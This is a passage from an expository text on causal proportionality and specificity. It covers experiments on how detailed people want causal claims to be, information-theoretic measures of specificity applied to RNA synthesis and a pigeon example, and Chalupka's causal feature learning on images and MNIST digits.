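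Blanchard and colleagues suggest that people penalize a cause more for being insufficient than for being unnecessary. This fits Woodward's distinction between implying a false dependence and omitting a real one. "It made holes because it is a yorgi" suggests that any yorgi would have made holes, whereas the claim that beta-molecules caused the arteritis only leaves out the other kind of molecule. People may instead penalize both defects equally, with some other feature of lower-level causes offsetting the penalty.

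Most participants therefore judged the cause of the holes as Kim's exclusion principle requires, but they didn't consistently apply his other premise. Of the 49 who counted being a yorgi as a cause of the arteritis, 29 denied that it caused the holes, although this majority is too small to be statistically reliable.

In all three experiments, the properties had at most two realizers, and participants were told how each one worked. People may be less willing to regard a realizer as a cause when the property has countless others, as the monkey's intention and the octagon sum do.

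### How much information a shorter claim loses

Woodward's (P*) ranks causal claims, which may all be true, by how fully they represent what an effect depends on. In *Building compressed causal models of the world*, Kinney and Lombrozo studied how people choose between such claims. They propose that people like causal claims to be short but dislike losing information about the effect.

In one of the stories, scientists raise the larvae of an invented insect in different tanks. Blue wings develop in 98% of the larvae in warm, humid tanks, 70% in warm, dry tanks, and 1% in cold tanks, whether humid or dry. "A warm tank causes blue wings" is shorter than "a warm, humid tank causes blue wings", but it leaves out the effect of humidity.

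Kinney and Lombrozo measure the loss with a causal version of mutual information, the average number of bits that the value of one variable gives about another. Let C be the cause variable and E the effect variable:

CMI(C, E) = Σ q(c) p(e | do(c)) log₂ [p(e | do(c)) / p(e)]

The sum covers every pair of values c and e. Here do(c) means that someone sets C to c by an intervention, and q(c) is the probability of that intervention. If Ĉ is a coarser variable that groups some values of C together, the information lost is

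L = CMI(C, E) − CMI(Ĉ, E).

If all four tanks are equally likely, a variable that distinguishes them gives 0.69 bits of information about wing colour, and one that distinguishes only warm from cold gives 0.63, a loss of 0.06 bits. The loss would be zero if humidity made no difference to wing colour in the warm tanks.

Participants rated, from −3 to 3, how good it would be to include each claim in a summary of the results. In the first experiment, they saw the claims together. In the second, they rated the short claim before seeing the detailed ones, so that it wouldn't seem redundant. The table compares the short claim with the detailed claim about the most effective condition, here warm and humid. Eta squared (η²) is the share of variance in the ratings associated with the difference between the two claims.

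| Experiment | Loss in bits | Claim with the higher average rating | η² | Participants who rated the short claim higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (450 people) | 0 | Short | 0.025 | 36% |
| 1 | 0.01 | No reliable difference | 0.005 | 21% |
| 1 | 0.06 | Detailed | 0.058 | 10% |
| 2 (483 people) | 0 | Short | 0.044 | 39% |
| 2 | 0.04 | Detailed | 0.036 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.11 | Detailed | 0.179 | 2% |

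Participants had only a weak preference for brevity. Even when the extra detail was useless, fewer than two in five rated the short claim higher. This result is close to Woodward's later view that redundant detail is not a defect in itself. Participants had a stronger dislike of losing information, although their average rating of the short claim stayed positive even when it left out the most information.

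A third experiment, with 458 participants, used a graded cause. The researchers divided a tank's temperature into four ranges and combined the middle two as "moderate". They also tested a rival explanation, that people prefer the claim with the greater causal contrast. Causal contrast is the difference between the effect's probability with the cause and without it. People still preferred the short claim when the researchers changed the contrast but kept the loss at zero, but they preferred the detailed claim when the loss rose to 0.06 bits (η² = 0.12).

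In all three experiments, some participants saw short claims that dropped a background condition, such as spraying the larvae with water, instead of merging values of one variable. Philosophers usually treat dropping a condition as a matter of stability and merging values as a matter of proportionality. Kinney and Lombrozo use the same measure of loss for both, and people's sensitivity to that loss did not reliably differ between them.

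### When the lost information has no use

In the fourth experiment, participants chose headache medicines for a pharmacy. Type-1 Reptol helped 85% or 98% of patients, depending on the version of the experiment, and Type-2 Reptol helped 70%. Both types of another ingredient, Psylo, helped 1%. Some participants had to stock any medicine that helped at least 50% of patients, so they didn't need to know the type of Reptol. For others, the threshold was 80%, so the type mattered because only Type-1 qualified.

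Kinney and Lombrozo measure the value of information by how much it improves a decision. If O is what the person can observe, a is an action and EU is expected utility, then

VOI(O) = Σ p(o) maxₐ EU(a | o) − maxₐ EU(a),

and the value lost by observing only a coarser variable Ô is VOI(O) − VOI(Ô). Suppose that the four medicines are equally common and that each correct stocking decision is worth one point. With a threshold of 80%, someone who knows the type always decides correctly. Someone who knows only the ingredient is right about Psylo but can be right about only half the Reptol, and so averages 0.75 points. The loss is worth 0.25 points. With a threshold of 50%, the ingredient is enough, and the loss is worth nothing.

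When the type was irrelevant to the decision, participants rated "Reptol" and "Type-1 Reptol" about equally as causes to mention (η² = 0.001). When the type mattered, they clearly preferred "Type-1 Reptol" (η² = 0.175). The analysis included 372 people and excluded 408 who failed comprehension checks. The overall pattern was similar when those 408 were included.

These ratings might reflect only rules of polite conversation, such as not telling a colleague more than necessary. To test this, researchers had 400 participants in a fifth experiment describe in their own words what they had learned. When the type was irrelevant to their decision, participants more often stated that it made no difference, and when it was relevant, they more often distinguished the types. The number of bits lost had no reliable effect.

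In the sixth experiment, 202 participants played a game in which they bought a note card to use later themselves. One card stated only that mushrooms were stronger remedies than flowers, while the other ranked all five remedies. The researchers estimated by regression that charging 20 extra gold coins for the detailed card cut the odds of choosing it by about 90%. The odds were about three times as high when remedies of the same kind, such as two mushrooms, differed greatly in strength as when they differed little. But another version of the experiment, with 182 participants, replicated only the effect of price. The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence that people consider the price of detail than that they consider how much information they would lose without it.

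In one experiment, participants predicted whether blocks sliding down ramps would cross a finish line, then took a surprise recall test. Their errors suggested that they had mainly remembered the causally relevant information. *Constructing causal stories* (Shin, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes an account that would explain this result, in which people predict by modelling how the data arose and focus on what is relevant to their goals. On the rival account, people learn simpler mappings for making predictions.

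### Eight vodkas or too much alcohol

Other experiments, which Kinney and Lombrozo acknowledge, found that people prefer more concrete explanations than proportionality recommends. Participants explaining a landslide gave higher ratings to an explanation that cited a slope of 37 degrees than to one that cited a steep slope. Yet they judged the steepness to be at least as much a cause as the exact angle. Across twelve everyday events, concrete explanations received an average rating of 77, and abstract ones 67. For example, the concrete explanation of a car accident cited eight vodka shots and three gin and tonics, while the abstract one cited an excessive amount of alcohol.

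Participants instead preferred abstract explanations when the concrete term was obscure. For example, they preferred a highly flammable material to ethyl chloride as the explanation for a warehouse fire. In another set of twelve similar events, abstract explanations averaged 82.5 and concrete ones 68.

Hitchcock's division of an explanation into an exact value and a rule makes sense of the reversal. Most people already know roughly how alcohol affects driving, so they learn from "eight vodkas" both what happened and that it was too much, but few know how easily ethyl chloride burns. It is an open question whether people store the value and the rule separately. Hitchcock thinks this would be hard to test, partly because questions containing the word "cause" may not distinguish the two.

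Kinney and Lombrozo reply that explaining a single event is a different task from finding a general pattern. Their own experiments concern general claims such as "Reptol reduces headaches", for which brevity may matter more. This difference may well reconcile the results, but it limits how far their experiments support proportionality, because Sophie's peck and a classifier's label for one photograph are both single events.

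Detail may also be useful in ways that proportionality does not measure. In *Abstractive Explanation, Experiential Explanation*, Aronowitz and Lombrozo observe that people often answer why-questions with stories full of concrete details, although most theories of what explanation is for favour general relationships.

### Whether usefulness should decide

None of these experiments can show by itself how anyone ought to explain an output. If most people preferred the exact activation vector, (P*) would be a poor description of their preferences, but it could still be good advice. Woodward still thinks the data matter. According to *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality*, he holds that evolution and learning have shaped human causal reasoning to serve people's goals, so how people reason is evidence about how to reason well.

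Kinney and Lombrozo turn this argument against (P*). If people often accept a loss of information, and their practice is a good guide, then a theory of good causal reasoning should allow some loss. Suppose that one brand of cigarettes is slightly more dangerous than the others. Someone who wants to avoid lung cancer will not smoke any brand, and so has no reason to find out which is worst. For this person, "smoking causes lung cancer" is detailed enough, although it omits the fact that the risk also depends on the brand.

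On this view, the right level of detail depends on what someone values. *Tell me your (cognitive) budget, and I'll tell you what you value* considers the reverse inference, from the level of detail someone chooses to what they value. For example, a speaker could say that living in a neighbourhood with many families increases bicycle purchases. If they instead specify an affluent neighbourhood with many families, they may reveal that affluence matters to their decisions.

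Woodward accepts that people trade proportionality off against simplicity, memory and ease of communication, but he doubts that there is one correct way to weigh them. If people all weighed them similarly, he would want to know why. If they didn't, he thinks that saying each person maximizes some utility function would explain little.

The disagreement also arises for the stop-sign classifier. Suppose an engineer sends every photograph with a confidence below 90% to a human reviewer. The exact confidence depends on the exact octagon sum, so a variable that records only whether the sum is high enough for 90% loses information, but the lost information doesn't affect this decision. Woodward could reply that the engineer wants to explain why the confidence was below 90%, and that the yes-or-no variable omits nothing relevant to that. Usefulness would then determine what to explain, and (P*)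 would determine which variable explains it.

The experiments don't show how much computation it would take to include more detail when explaining a network. The participants read a few percentages and had limited time and memory, whereas a computer can store 512 activations and test changes to them with little computation. Human limits justify keeping an explanation short for its readers, but not leaving variables out of a program that edits activations.

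## Causal specificity, measured on the making of RNA

Philosophers of biology have also used bits to measure causal specificity, in a debate about whether genes deserve their special place in explanations. When a cell makes RNA, an enzyme called RNA polymerase moves along a stretch of DNA and builds an RNA molecule with a matching sequence. In many organisms, splicing factors then cut parts out of the RNA and join the rest, so one gene can yield several products. Changing the DNA, removing the polymerase or altering the splicing can each change which RNA the cell makes, so all three count as causes under Woodward's minimal condition.

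Biologists nevertheless describe DNA as carrying information and the polymerase as part of the machinery that reads it. Supporters of developmental systems theory, who stress how many resources besides genes go into building an organism, object to taking this difference for granted. Weber, in *Which Kind of Causal Specificity Matters Biologically?*, accepts that anyone who gives DNA a special causal role has to explain what that role is. One promising explanation is that DNA is a more *specific* cause of the product than the polymerase is.

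### Fine control and one-to-one correspondence

In 2010 Woodward distinguished two things that scientists mean when they call a cause specific. One is fine-grained control, which is how finely the values of a cause control the values of its effect. *On Calcott's permissive and instructive cause distinction* (Bourrat 2019) discusses the example of a radio. The power switch and the tuning dial both affect what we hear, but the switch only turns the sound on and off, while each of the dial's eight positions selects a different station. In the making of RNA, DNA seems to be like the dial and the polymerase like the switch.

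The other notion is one-to-one correspondence between causes and effects. Smoking and lung cancer correspond poorly, because smoking also causes other diseases and asbestos also causes lung cancer. Woodward mostly applied this notion to whole variables, but Bourrat applies it to their values, so each value of the cause should produce exactly one value of the effect, and each value of the effect should come from exactly one value of the cause.

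A cause can be specific in one sense and not in the other. The positions of an ordinary light switch correspond one-to-one to the lamp's states, but the switch controls only two outcomes. A dimmer with 100 positions and 10 levels of brightness gives finer control, but ten positions produce each level. Those surplus positions would be a defect under clause (b) of Woodward's (P), but not under (P*).

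### Entropy and mutual information

To compare causes by degree of control, we need a measure of how uncertain an effect is and how much of that uncertainty a cause removes. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy. For an effect variable E with values e,

H(E) = −Σ p(e) log₂ p(e).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. Four equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 2 bits, and identifying one of them takes two yes-or-no questions. Entropy is lower when some outcomes are more likely than others. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of 0.47 bits.

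Now suppose that someone sets the cause C to the value c with probability q(c). The average uncertainty about E that remains is the conditional entropy,

H(E|C) = −Σ q(c) Σ p(e|do(c)) log₂ p(e|do(c)),

where the inner sum covers the values of E. Mutual information is the reduction in uncertainty:

I(C;E) = H(E) − H(E|C).

Kinney and Lombrozo used this quantity to calculate how much a shorter claim leaves out. Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues had earlier proposed it, in *Measuring Causal Specificity* (2015), as a measure of how specific a cause is. If every value of C has some chance of being chosen, the measure is above zero exactly when C meets Woodward's minimal condition.

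The interventions matter because ordinary mutual information measures only correlation. Simoes (2024) notes that programs that build decision trees commonly use it, under the name "information gain", to choose which variable to split the data on. Such a program could use a barometer to predict storms, since the barometer's reading and storms share a good deal of information. But setting the barometer's needle by hand doesn't affect the weather, so the causal version of mutual information is zero.

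### Four sequences and one polymerase

In the simplest model by Griffiths and colleagues, a cell has one of four DNA sequences, all equally likely, and its polymerase is present half the time. When the polymerase is present, each sequence produces its own RNA. When it is absent, there is no RNA. The effect therefore has five values. "No RNA" has a probability of 1/2 and each of the four products has a probability of 1/8, so

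H(RNA) = 1/2 × 1 + 4 × 1/8 × 3 = 2 bits.

If a researcher sets the DNA sequence, the only remaining uncertainty is whether the polymerase is present. That is 1 bit, so DNA gives 2 − 1 = 1 bit of information about the RNA. If the researcher instead sets the polymerase, half the time there is no RNA and no uncertainty, and the other half there are four equally likely products, or 2 bits of uncertainty. The average is 1 bit, so the polymerase also gives 2 − 1 = 1 bit. By this measure the two causes are equally specific, even though the DNA determines which RNA is made and the polymerase determines only whether any is made.

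The tie depends on the numbers in the model. If there are n equally likely sequences and the polymerase is present with probability p, DNA gives p log₂ n bits, and the polymerase gives the entropy, in bits, of flipping a coin that lands heads with probability p.

| Possible sequences | Polymerase present | Information from DNA (bits) | Information from polymerase (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% of the time | 1 | 1 |
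| 16 | 50% | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 90% | 1.8 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 10% | 0.2 | 0.47 |
| 4 | Always | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 1 |

Griffiths and colleagues conclude that the specificity of a cause is not well defined without a probability distribution over its values. The table shows that specificity also depends on the distribution of the other causes. The chemistry is the same in every row, but DNA becomes less specific when the polymerase is usually missing.

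As Bourrat describes it, Brett Calcott handles this second kind of dependence by measuring each cause while holding the others fixed. DNA gives 2 bits when the polymerase is present, and the polymerase still gives 1 bit when the DNA sequence is fixed. This breaks the tie in favour of DNA, but the investigator still has to choose a probability for each sequence.

### Which variation to count

A researcher has at least three options: treat all possible values of the cause as equally likely, use their actual frequencies in some population, or compare only the biologically relevant values.

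Griffiths and colleagues used actual variation to compare DNA with splicing. One of their cases is the fruit fly gene *Dscam*. The cell can splice its RNA in 38,016 ways, each leading to a different protein. If all of these are equally likely, splicing has a specificity of log₂ 38,016, or 15.2 bits. The neurons in one fly's brain all have the same version of the gene, so its DNA has a specificity of zero.

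| Case | Splicing (bits) | DNA (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| *Dscam* in the neurons of a fruit fly | 15.2 | 0 |
| Two related human genes, with 3 splice variants each | 1.6 | 1 |
| About 100 vertebrate genes for cell adhesion, with about 150 variants each | 7.2 | 6.6 |

Weber objects that these figures do not measure actual variation. Griffiths and colleagues lacked data on how common each splice variant is, so they assumed equal frequencies, which no real population is likely to have. If one of three variants made up 98% of the total and the others 1% each, splicing would have a specificity of 0.16 bits instead of the 1.6 bits that equal frequencies give. Weber also thinks that, even with perfect data, a measure that changes with every population would be of little use for comparing causes in general.

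Counting every possible value has the opposite problem, because some possible values are absurd. Weber imagines splicing machinery that recognizes a different sequence after each cut, in an order set by a hypothetical intervention. If all such machines count as values of the splicing variable, its specificity becomes enormous. The same argument applies to the molecules that match each three-letter "word" of RNA to an amino acid, the building block of proteins. An intervention that changed the matching after every step could produce almost any protein from the same RNA.

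Weber therefore counts only values that a "biologically normal" intervention could produce. Such an intervention must have a non-negligible chance of occurring naturally and be compatible with the normal functioning of the rest of the organism. These conditions allow a mutation of a single DNA letter but exclude machinery that changes its rules after every cut.

Griffiths and colleagues had suggested that splicing would also vary more over evolutionary time. Weber replies that a cell's splicing enzymes recognize specific marker sequences in the RNA. If the enzymes evolved to recognize different markers, they would probably find none in the existing RNA and would not splice it at all. The splicing of a given gene could therefore vary little beyond what already occurs.

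DNA has much more. A gene with 999 letters can specify a protein with 333 amino acids, and there are 20 amino acids to choose from at each position. If all the resulting proteins are equally likely, the DNA has a specificity of 333 × log₂ 20, or about 1,439 bits. (Weber gives 1,441.6.) Almost none of these proteins will ever exist, so Weber also calculates a modest case in which mutations change just two of the amino acids:

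log₂ [(333 × 332 / 2) × 20²] ≈ 24.4 bits.

This is still well above the 15.2 bits for splicing in *Dscam*, though it is somewhat too high. Changing one letter of a three-letter word can produce only nine other words, and so at most nine other amino acids. Replacing 20² with 9² lowers the result to 22.1 bits, which is still above the figure for splicing.

More seriously, Weber also treats the variants as equally likely, although mutations are rare and most cells inherit an unchanged gene. If one lineage in a thousand carried such a double change, and all the changes were equally likely, the gene would have a specificity of about 0.04 bits. Biological normality determines which values to include but not how to weight them, and the ranking of DNA above splicing depends on the weights.

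*How Biological Technology Should Inform the Causal Selection Debate* argues that a quantitative estimate can't settle the dispute until philosophers agree on which kind of fine-grained influence is most relevant. That choice presumably depends on what someone wants to explain. Splicing explains why two neurons in the same fly make different proteins, since their genes are the same, while DNA may explain why two flies do. According to *Causal selection in context* (2025), philosophers now agree that scientists' interests affect which causes they emphasize, but disagree about whether this makes the choice arbitrary. It doesn't seem arbitrary in the fly's case, because once we have chosen which cells to compare, which of their causes differ is a matter of fact.

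### Variation of information

Mutual information measures control but not one-to-one correspondence. Bourrat (2018), in *Variation of information as a measure of one-to-one causal specificity*, shows this with two strains of bacteria. In one strain, a gene has four equally likely variants, of which two make the bacteria resistant to an antibiotic and two do not. In the other, the gene has only two variants, one that makes the bacteria resistant and one that does not. The gene gives 1 bit of information about resistance in both strains. But replacing one variant with another at random always changes resistance in the second strain, and does so only two times out of three in the first.

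Bourrat measures the mismatch between cause and effect by adding two conditional entropies:

VI(C;E) = H(E|C) + H(C|E).

H(E|C) is the uncertainty about the effect that remains once we know the cause. H(C|E) is the uncertainty about the cause that remains once we know the effect, so it measures detail in the cause that the effect doesn't reflect. If VI is 0, cause and effect correspond perfectly. VI is 0 bits for the strain with two variants. It is 1 bit for the strain with four, because knowing that a bacterium is resistant leaves two variants possible.

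Variables with many values tend to have a larger VI simply because there is more to be uncertain about. To compare them, Bourrat divides by the joint entropy H(C,E), which is the uncertainty about both variables together:

NVI(C;E) = VI(C;E) / H(C,E).

This normalized figure ranges from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (no connection). It breaks the tie in the RNA model, but not in the direction most people would expect.

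| Possible sequences | NVI for DNA | NVI for polymerase | Closer to one-to-one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.50 | Polymerase |
| 8 | 0.625 | 0.60 | Polymerase |
| 16 | 0.60 | 0.67 | DNA |

With four sequences, DNA corresponds less well to the product than the polymerase does, because each sequence sometimes yields its own RNA and sometimes none. As the number of sequences grows, the polymerase becomes the worse match, because its presence is compatible with more and more products. Bourrat suggests calling a cause highly specific only when it has both high mutual information and low variation of information. Real genes have far more than 16 possible sequences, so DNA would do better than the polymerase on both measures, at least when the polymerase is present half the time.

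### Formulas for proportionality

The same quantities can measure proportionality, which concerns how we describe a cause. Arnaud Pocheville, Paul Griffiths and Karola Stotz proposed in 2017 that we choose the description that maximizes I(C;E) while minimizing H(C|E). In the strain with four variants, this means merging the two that cause resistance into one value and the two that do not into another. The merged variable still gives 1 bit of information about resistance, and H(C|E) falls from 1 bit to 0.

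Bourrat thinks this is good advice for a single experiment but not for a research programme. After the merger, changing the gene in the first strain means replacing either of two DNA sequences with either of two others. In the second strain, it means replacing one particular sequence with another. These are different physical interventions, so a biologist comparing many strains has reason to keep the variants separate, even where the distinction makes no difference. Bourrat would choose the description that works best for the whole class of phenomena, but admits there is no obvious way to decide which class a case belongs to.

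The rule has two goals, which can conflict. Gebharter and Eronen (2023), in *Quantifying Proportionality and the Limits of Higher-Level Causation and Explanation*, combine them in one number. They divide mutual information by three different entropies to get three measures:

- SPECc = I(C;E) / H(E), the share of the uncertainty about the effect that the cause removes. They use this as their measure of causal power or control.
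- SPECe = I(C;E) / H(C), the share of the cause's own detail that the effect reflects.
- PROP = I(C;E) / H(C,E), their measure of proportionality.

PROP equals 1 − NVI, so it is 1 when the correspondence is perfect. Gebharter and Eronen connect it to the two clauses of Woodward's (P), with clause (a) corresponding to a low H(E|C) and clause (b) to a low H(C|E). PROP falls if either conditional entropy rises.

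### The pigeon in bits

Suppose that Sophie sees one of eight equally likely shades, and that two of them, scarlet and crimson, are red. She pecks at those two, so the probability of a peck is 1/4, and

H(PECK) = 1/4 × log₂ 4 + 3/4 × log₂ (4/3) = 0.81 bits.

The variable with a value for every shade has an entropy of 3 bits. Knowing the shade removes all uncertainty about whether Sophie pecks, so it gives 0.81 bits of information. Knowing the value of RED gives the same information about pecking, but RED has an entropy of only 0.81 bits.

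SCARLET removes only some of the uncertainty. If the target is scarlet, Sophie certainly pecks. If it isn't, which happens 7/8 of the time, she pecks only at crimson, one of the seven remaining shades, so the uncertainty about pecking is 0.59 bits. The average remaining uncertainty is 7/8 × 0.59 = 0.52 bits, so SCARLET gives 0.81 − 0.52 = 0.29 bits.

| Cause variable | Own entropy | Information about pecking | Uncertainty left about pecking, H(E\|C) | Unused detail, H(C\|E) | PROP |
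|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shade | 3 | 0.81 | 0 | 2.19 | 0.27 |
| Red or not red | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Scarlet or not scarlet | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.28 |

SCARLET has less mutual information with the effect than RED does, but the full list of shades has the same amount as RED. Only a penalty for unused detail can separate those two. The rule of Pocheville and his colleagues also selects RED, because RED gives as much information as any description can and has no unused detail. In *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality*, Kinney and Lombrozo present mutual information alone as Pocheville and his colleagues' measure of proportionality. On that reading, RED and the list of shades tie, as they do under Woodward's (P*).

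PROP is less convincing about the other two variables. It ranks the full list of shades just below SCARLET, although we can always predict from the shade whether Sophie would peck, and we can't predict from SCARLET whether she would peck at crimson. The penalty also depends on how finely we divide the colours. If we split each shade into a lighter and a darker version, the list's entropy rises to 4 bits and its score drops from 0.27 to 0.20, though Sophie behaves as before. Further splitting can bring the score as close to zero as we like.

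None of the measures solves Franklin-Hall's problem by itself either. If a coin toss decides whether the target is scarlet or cyan, the scarlet-or-cyan variable gives 1 bit of information about pecking and has a PROP of 1. We can exclude this variable only by requiring every candidate to cover the same possibilities with the same probabilities. It then fails because it has no value for the other six shades.

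### More proportional but less informative

Unlike (P*), PROP can favour a coarse variable that loses information about the effect. Gebharter and Eronen give an example involving a mental state and its neural realizers. In it, a neural variable X has four equally likely values, which produce an effect with probabilities of 50%, 80%, 20% and 20%. A mental variable A has two values, one realized by the first two values of X and the other by the last two.

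| Measure | Mental variable A | Neural variable X |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the effect | 0.16 bits | 0.19 bits |
| SPECc | 0.158 | 0.195 |
| PROP | 0.085 | 0.069 |

The mental variable omits the difference between 50% and 80%, but it has so much less unused detail that it still scores as more proportional. A follower of Kinney and Lombrozo might welcome this as a reasonable compromise between brevity and information. But the formula fixes the trade-off regardless of how anyone plans to use the information.

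For SPECc, a coarse variable can never win. The value of X fixes the value of A, and A affects the outcome only through X, so A cannot give information about the effect that X lacks. At best they tie, which happens when

I(X;E|A) = 0,

meaning that once we know A, learning X removes no further uncertainty about the effect. Together with the requirement that A give some information about the effect, this is a version in bits of Woodward's conditional irrelevance.

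Gebharter and Eronen conclude that a mental state, however proportional it is, has no causal power beyond that of its neural realizer, and that a psychological explanation can be as good as a neural one but not better. They add that by dropping clause (b), Woodward in effect gave up proportionality and adopted specificity. They assume that an explanation is better the more information it gives about how the effect would have varied. Anyone who thinks, as Strevens does, that irrelevant detail in itself makes an explanation worse would not accept this assumption.

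They are also sceptical of List and Menzies's expectation that most causal relations in psychology are realization-insensitive. They translate this as the requirement that every realizer of a mental state give the effect the same probability. When it holds, the mental state is at least as proportional as its realizer. But if one realizer gave a probability of 0.70 and another 0.69, the requirement would fail, and such differences are probably common in something as complicated as a brain. An explanation that ignored so small a difference would lose almost nothing, because if the two realizers were equally likely, knowing which was present would remove less than 0.0001 bits of uncertainty about the effect.

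Comparisons between levels also go wrong if the distribution changes from one level to the other. With eight equally likely shades, a red target appears a quarter of the time, and the full list of shades gives 0.81 bits of information about pecking. If a researcher instead tosses a coin to decide whether the target will be red, RED gives 1 bit. The general variable then appears to have more control than the detailed one only because the researcher used red targets more often. The shades would also give 1 bit if they appeared with the new frequencies.

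### Steering a network's output

In the stop-sign classifier, a unit that only has to be active for the network to give any label at all would be like the polymerase. The octagon sum is more like the tuning dial, but how much control it gives depends on which output is measured. Suppose a researcher sets the sum to 1, 3, 5 or 7 with equal probability. The label is "stop sign" for the last three settings, while the classifier's confidence is different for all four.

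| Variable | Own entropy (bits) | Information about the label (bits) | Information about the confidence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Octagon sum | 2 | 0.81 | 2 |
| Whether the sum exceeds 2 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

As before, the yes-or-no summary is enough for the label but not for the confidence. A variable with k values gives at most log₂ k bits, so a yes-or-no variable gives at most 1. But having many values does not guarantee many bits, since three of the sum's four values give the same label.

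These figures hold only for the four settings and their equal probabilities. If the researcher had used just 3, 5 and 7, the sum would have given no information about the label and 1.58 bits about the confidence. If the settings instead followed a collection of street photographs in which only 1% of the sums exceeded 2, the sum would give just 0.08 bits about the label. Weber's criterion suggests a reason to prefer settings that real photographs produce, but as with mutations, a researcher would still have to decide whether to weight them by how often they occur. (Continuous activations need further choices, such as how finely to divide their values.)

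To show that an internal variable is a specific cause of an output, in the sense of fine-grained control, a researcher therefore has to set the variable to many different values, show that different values produce different outputs, and report how often each value was used.

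## Causal feature learning and the handwritten digit

Each version of proportionality so far compares candidate causes that someone has already proposed. A researcher studying a network may have thousands of activation vectors and no candidates. *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2014) describes a procedure that constructs the cause variable from detailed data. They developed it for images, where the details are pixels and the effect is the behaviour of the person or system that sees the image. Two images belong to the same group if the behaviour is equally probable whichever one is shown, and each group is one value of the cause.

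### Horizontal and vertical bars

In their main example, the behaviour could be a neuron's firing after someone sees an image. Two hidden events occur independently, each half the time. One puts a vertical bar in the image and also makes the neuron more likely to fire, by a route that bypasses the image. The other puts a horizontal bar in the image. The neuron responds to horizontal bars but not to vertical ones. The table uses the probabilities for this example from Chalupka's *Automated Macro-scale Causal Hypothesis Formation Based on Micro-scale Observation* (2017), written as fractions.

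| Bars in the image | Probability of firing when the image occurs naturally | Probability of firing when an experimenter shows the image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1/6 |
| Vertical only | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Horizontal only | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| Both | 1 | 5/6 |

The observational partition groups images by the middle column. If I is the image and T the behaviour, images i and j belong together when

P(T | I = i) = P(T | I = j).

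This gives four classes. The causal partition groups images by the last column, so i and j belong together when

P(T | man(I = i)) = P(T | man(I = j)),

where "man" means that someone sets the pixels without changing anything else. This gives two classes.

The columns differ because the hidden event that causes the vertical bars also affects whether the neuron fires. An image with only a horizontal bar occurs naturally only when that event is absent, and the neuron then fires with probability 2/3. An experimenter can show the same image whether or not the event has occurred. The event occurs half the time, and the neuron is then certain to fire, so the average probability is (2/3 + 1)/2 = 5/6.

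The visual cause is the variable with one value for each causal class. Here, that variable is whether the image contains a horizontal bar. The vertical bar is a spurious correlate. The neuron fires two-thirds of the time when a vertical bar occurs naturally and one-third of the time otherwise, but drawing one by hand doesn't change how often the neuron fires. An ordinary classifier trained to predict firing would use both bars.

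### One experiment for each observational class

Finding the causal partition directly would mean showing every possible image many times, and there are 2¹⁰⁰ black-and-white images with just 100 pixels. Chalupka and colleagues avoid this with their Causal Coarsening Theorem. According to the theorem, the causal partition is almost always a coarsening of the observational one, so images with the same natural probability also have the same experimental probability. The procedure is then:

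1. Use recorded data to group images by the natural probability of the behaviour.
2. Show one image from each group and measure the behaviour.
3. Merge the groups that give the same result.
4. Train a neural network to predict the causal class of any image.

For the bars, this takes four experimental conditions and merges four groups into two.

"Almost always" means that exceptions require an exact coincidence. Suppose the hidden event and the horizontal bar each raised the probability of firing by exactly 1/2. Images with only a vertical bar and images with only a horizontal bar would then both have a natural probability of 1/2 and fall into one observational class, although an experimenter would measure 1/4 for the first kind and 3/4 for the second. Any difference between the two influences would put the two kinds of image in separate classes. With limited data, however, a near coincidence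 can be just as misleading, because the researcher may be unable to distinguish 0.50 from 0.51.

The original theorem contained an error, and Chalupka's 2017 version adds the assumption that coarse groups reflect real groupings in nature rather than probabilities that happen to match. Chalupka acknowledges that, by the same mathematical standard, coarse causal variables would almost never exist. The theorem is therefore useful only to someone who already has reason to expect such variables.

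### Turning a 9 into a 0

The procedure also learns a manipulator function, which changes an image just enough to move it into another causal class. Ideally it returns the closest image in the target class. In practice, the algorithm starts from an image i and searches for an image j that minimizes

(1 − α)|C(j) − k| + α d(i, j).

Here C(j) is the network's prediction for the new image, k is the target value, d is the distance between the two images, and α sets the weight given to that distance. The researchers then check what behaviour the altered images actually produce, add the results to the training data and retrain the network.

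In a simulation with the bars, almost 40% of the first round of alterations failed to change the behaviour as intended. These early failures resemble adversarial examples, which are small changes to an image that fool a classifier. Each failure gave the network a new training image labelled with the correct causal class. After twenty rounds, the failure rate was about 6%.

The handwritten-digit experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of images of the digits 0 to 9. The behaviour was whether people recognized a particular digit, such as a 7. For each digit, Chalupka and colleagues trained a separate network on 2,500 images of that digit and 2,500 of others, with 1,250 more images for validation. They then used each network to alter 1,000 of its training images, changing examples of the network's digit into something else and changing other digits into that digit.

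This produced 10,000 altered images per round. The researchers mixed them together and showed each one to five online annotators, who typed the digit they saw, or a question mark if they couldn't recognize one. The majority answer became the image's label. Each round involved 200 annotators, who labelled 250 images each. The researchers then added the labelled images to the training data and repeated the process.

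The error rate fell over successive rounds, as it had for the bars, but the average size of the alterations grew. People still saw a 9 when only a few pixels had changed, so the networks had to learn to remove and add whole strokes.

The experiment tested the manipulator, but not the step from observational to causal classes. People had labelled the MNIST images after being shown them, so the labels were already causal in the researchers' sense. The researchers also assumed that each image would lead people to report the digit either always or never. The networks were tiny by today's standards, with at most two hidden layers of 300 units.

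### From the Pacific Ocean to a Python package

A later version of the method groups the values of the effect as well as the cause. Chalupka reports applying it to 13,140 pairs of wind and sea-temperature maps covering 36 years in the equatorial Pacific. The algorithm had no information about when El Niño, a warming of the eastern Pacific that recurs at irregular intervals, had occurred. When it divided the temperature maps into four groups, over 75% of the maps in one group met the usual threshold for El Niño, and over 75% in another met the threshold for its cold counterpart, La Niña. A standard clustering method, which groups maps by how similar they look, never did better, even with 16 groups. But nobody had intervened on the winds, so the wind and temperature classes were observational, and the causal relation between them remained a hypothesis.

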